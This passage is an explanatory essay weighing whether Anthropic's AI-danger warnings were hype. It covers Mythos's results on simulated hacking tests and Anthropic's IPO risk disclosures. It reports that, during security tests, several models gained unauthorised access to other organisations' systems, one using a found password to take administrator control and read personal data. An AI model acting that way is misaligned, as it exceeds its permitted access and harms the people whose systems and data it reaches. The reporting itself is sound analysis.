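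Whether the announcement was hype depends partly on whether Mythos could do what Anthropic said. Britain's AI Security Institute, which does not sell AI, tested it within a week. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also had it attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The next best model, also one of Anthropic's, completed an average of 16 steps.

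The simulated network had no defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The institute therefore could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected company. It was more confident about small, poorly defended companies.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had early access to Mythos and released a single new version that fixed 271 flaws the model had found. The security company AISLE, however, showed that small, cheap models could detect some of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. But AISLE gave them the relevant section of code, and knowing where to look is a large part of the work. AISLE also sells its own AI security tools, so it had a reason to argue that nobody needs the most expensive model.

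Mythos's abilities were therefore real, but they were unusual for only a few weeks. By the end of April the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found it about as good at hacking. GPT-5.5 completed the same simulated attack in two of ten attempts. OpenAI had already released it to the public, with safeguards, which somewhat supports Altman's view that Anthropic had overstated the danger. But OpenAI was also preparing a less restricted version for security work, and it limited that version to vetted defenders. In practice, the two companies disagreed mainly about how much to restrict access.

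Altman could still be right that the fear was good for business. Within days of the announcement, the US Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve had called in the heads of the largest American banks to discuss Mythos, which drew the attention of valuable potential customers. But Anthropic could not sell the model to most of those banks, and the publicity also reached officials with the power to restrict it. Two months later the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos's successor.

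### Extinction in a prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement describing its business and the risks to investors. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft in June 2026 and published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26.

The risk section takes up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compared its length with that of other technology companies' risk sections. Anthropic's ran to about 69,800 words and Meta's to 15,600. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that increasingly autonomous systems might cause large-scale harm without human involvement. It added that its models write much of its code and carry out a growing part of its safety research, so a misbehaving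 model could undermine the work meant to detect it. It also doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover the cost of a catastrophe.

Executives can exaggerate in an interview with few legal consequences, but the rules for a registration statement are stricter. Under the U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, investors can sue everyone who signed the statement, as well as the directors, if it misstates an important fact or leaves out one that it needed to include.

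This makes the document weaker evidence of sincerity than it first appears, because the law mostly punishes companies for saying too little. Shareholders may sue a company that is harmed by a danger it left out, but a company has little to fear from warning about a disaster that never happens. Lawyers therefore tend to include everything. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, an expert on stock-market listings at the University of Florida, said that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Lawsuits over the wording of such warnings also rarely succeed. The law firm Katten quotes a federal court that in 2024 called decisions upholding fraud claims on this basis "relatively uncommon".

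Anthropic's statements about what has happened deserve more weight than its statements about what might happen. According to Mills, it disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals of their own. If any of this were false, investors could point to a specific false statement, which is much harder to do with a sentence about what AI "could" do to humanity.

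The founders' letter to investors, also in the filing, is closer to a sales pitch. They wrote that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", and described Anthropic as founded largely to bring about AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. This is the closest thing to documentary support for the critics' theory, because the founders linked the technology's danger to its power when addressing potential shareholders.

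But Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thought Anthropic was playing down the danger. He wrote that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated keeping AI under control as a fairly ordinary problem. He thought it wanted credit for a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. He also noted that its central business plan was to have AI improve AI, and that it expected to lose to its rivals otherwise. If fear of extinction attracted investors, a company trying to raise tens of billions of dollars would presumably have emphasized it more.

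The warnings did not prevent Anthropic from selling shares to the public. The shares began trading on November 19 at $111.50, up from an offer price of $83, and fell to about $95 by the afternoon. The company raised $81.3 billion, the most in any stock-market listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. CBS News valued the whole company at more than $2 trillion at the day's peak of $114.99 a share, while Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, valued it at over $1.3 trillion with the shares at about $97. The fall in the share price is too small to explain that difference, so the two valuations were probably based on different share counts.

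Investors may have bought because of the warnings, despite them or without thinking about them, and we can't tell which from the price. Nvidia's value also soared while Jensen Huang was comparing AI to a microwave oven, so a company could evidently become enormously valuable in this period without its chief executive warning about the end of the world. The lower figure for Anthropic was well short of the $2 trillion that some had expected, but that doesn't show that the warnings frightened investors away. Tangermann pointed to their worries about debt and spending on data centres, a scandal at Nvidia, and the election of a Congress in which opponents of data centres would have more power.
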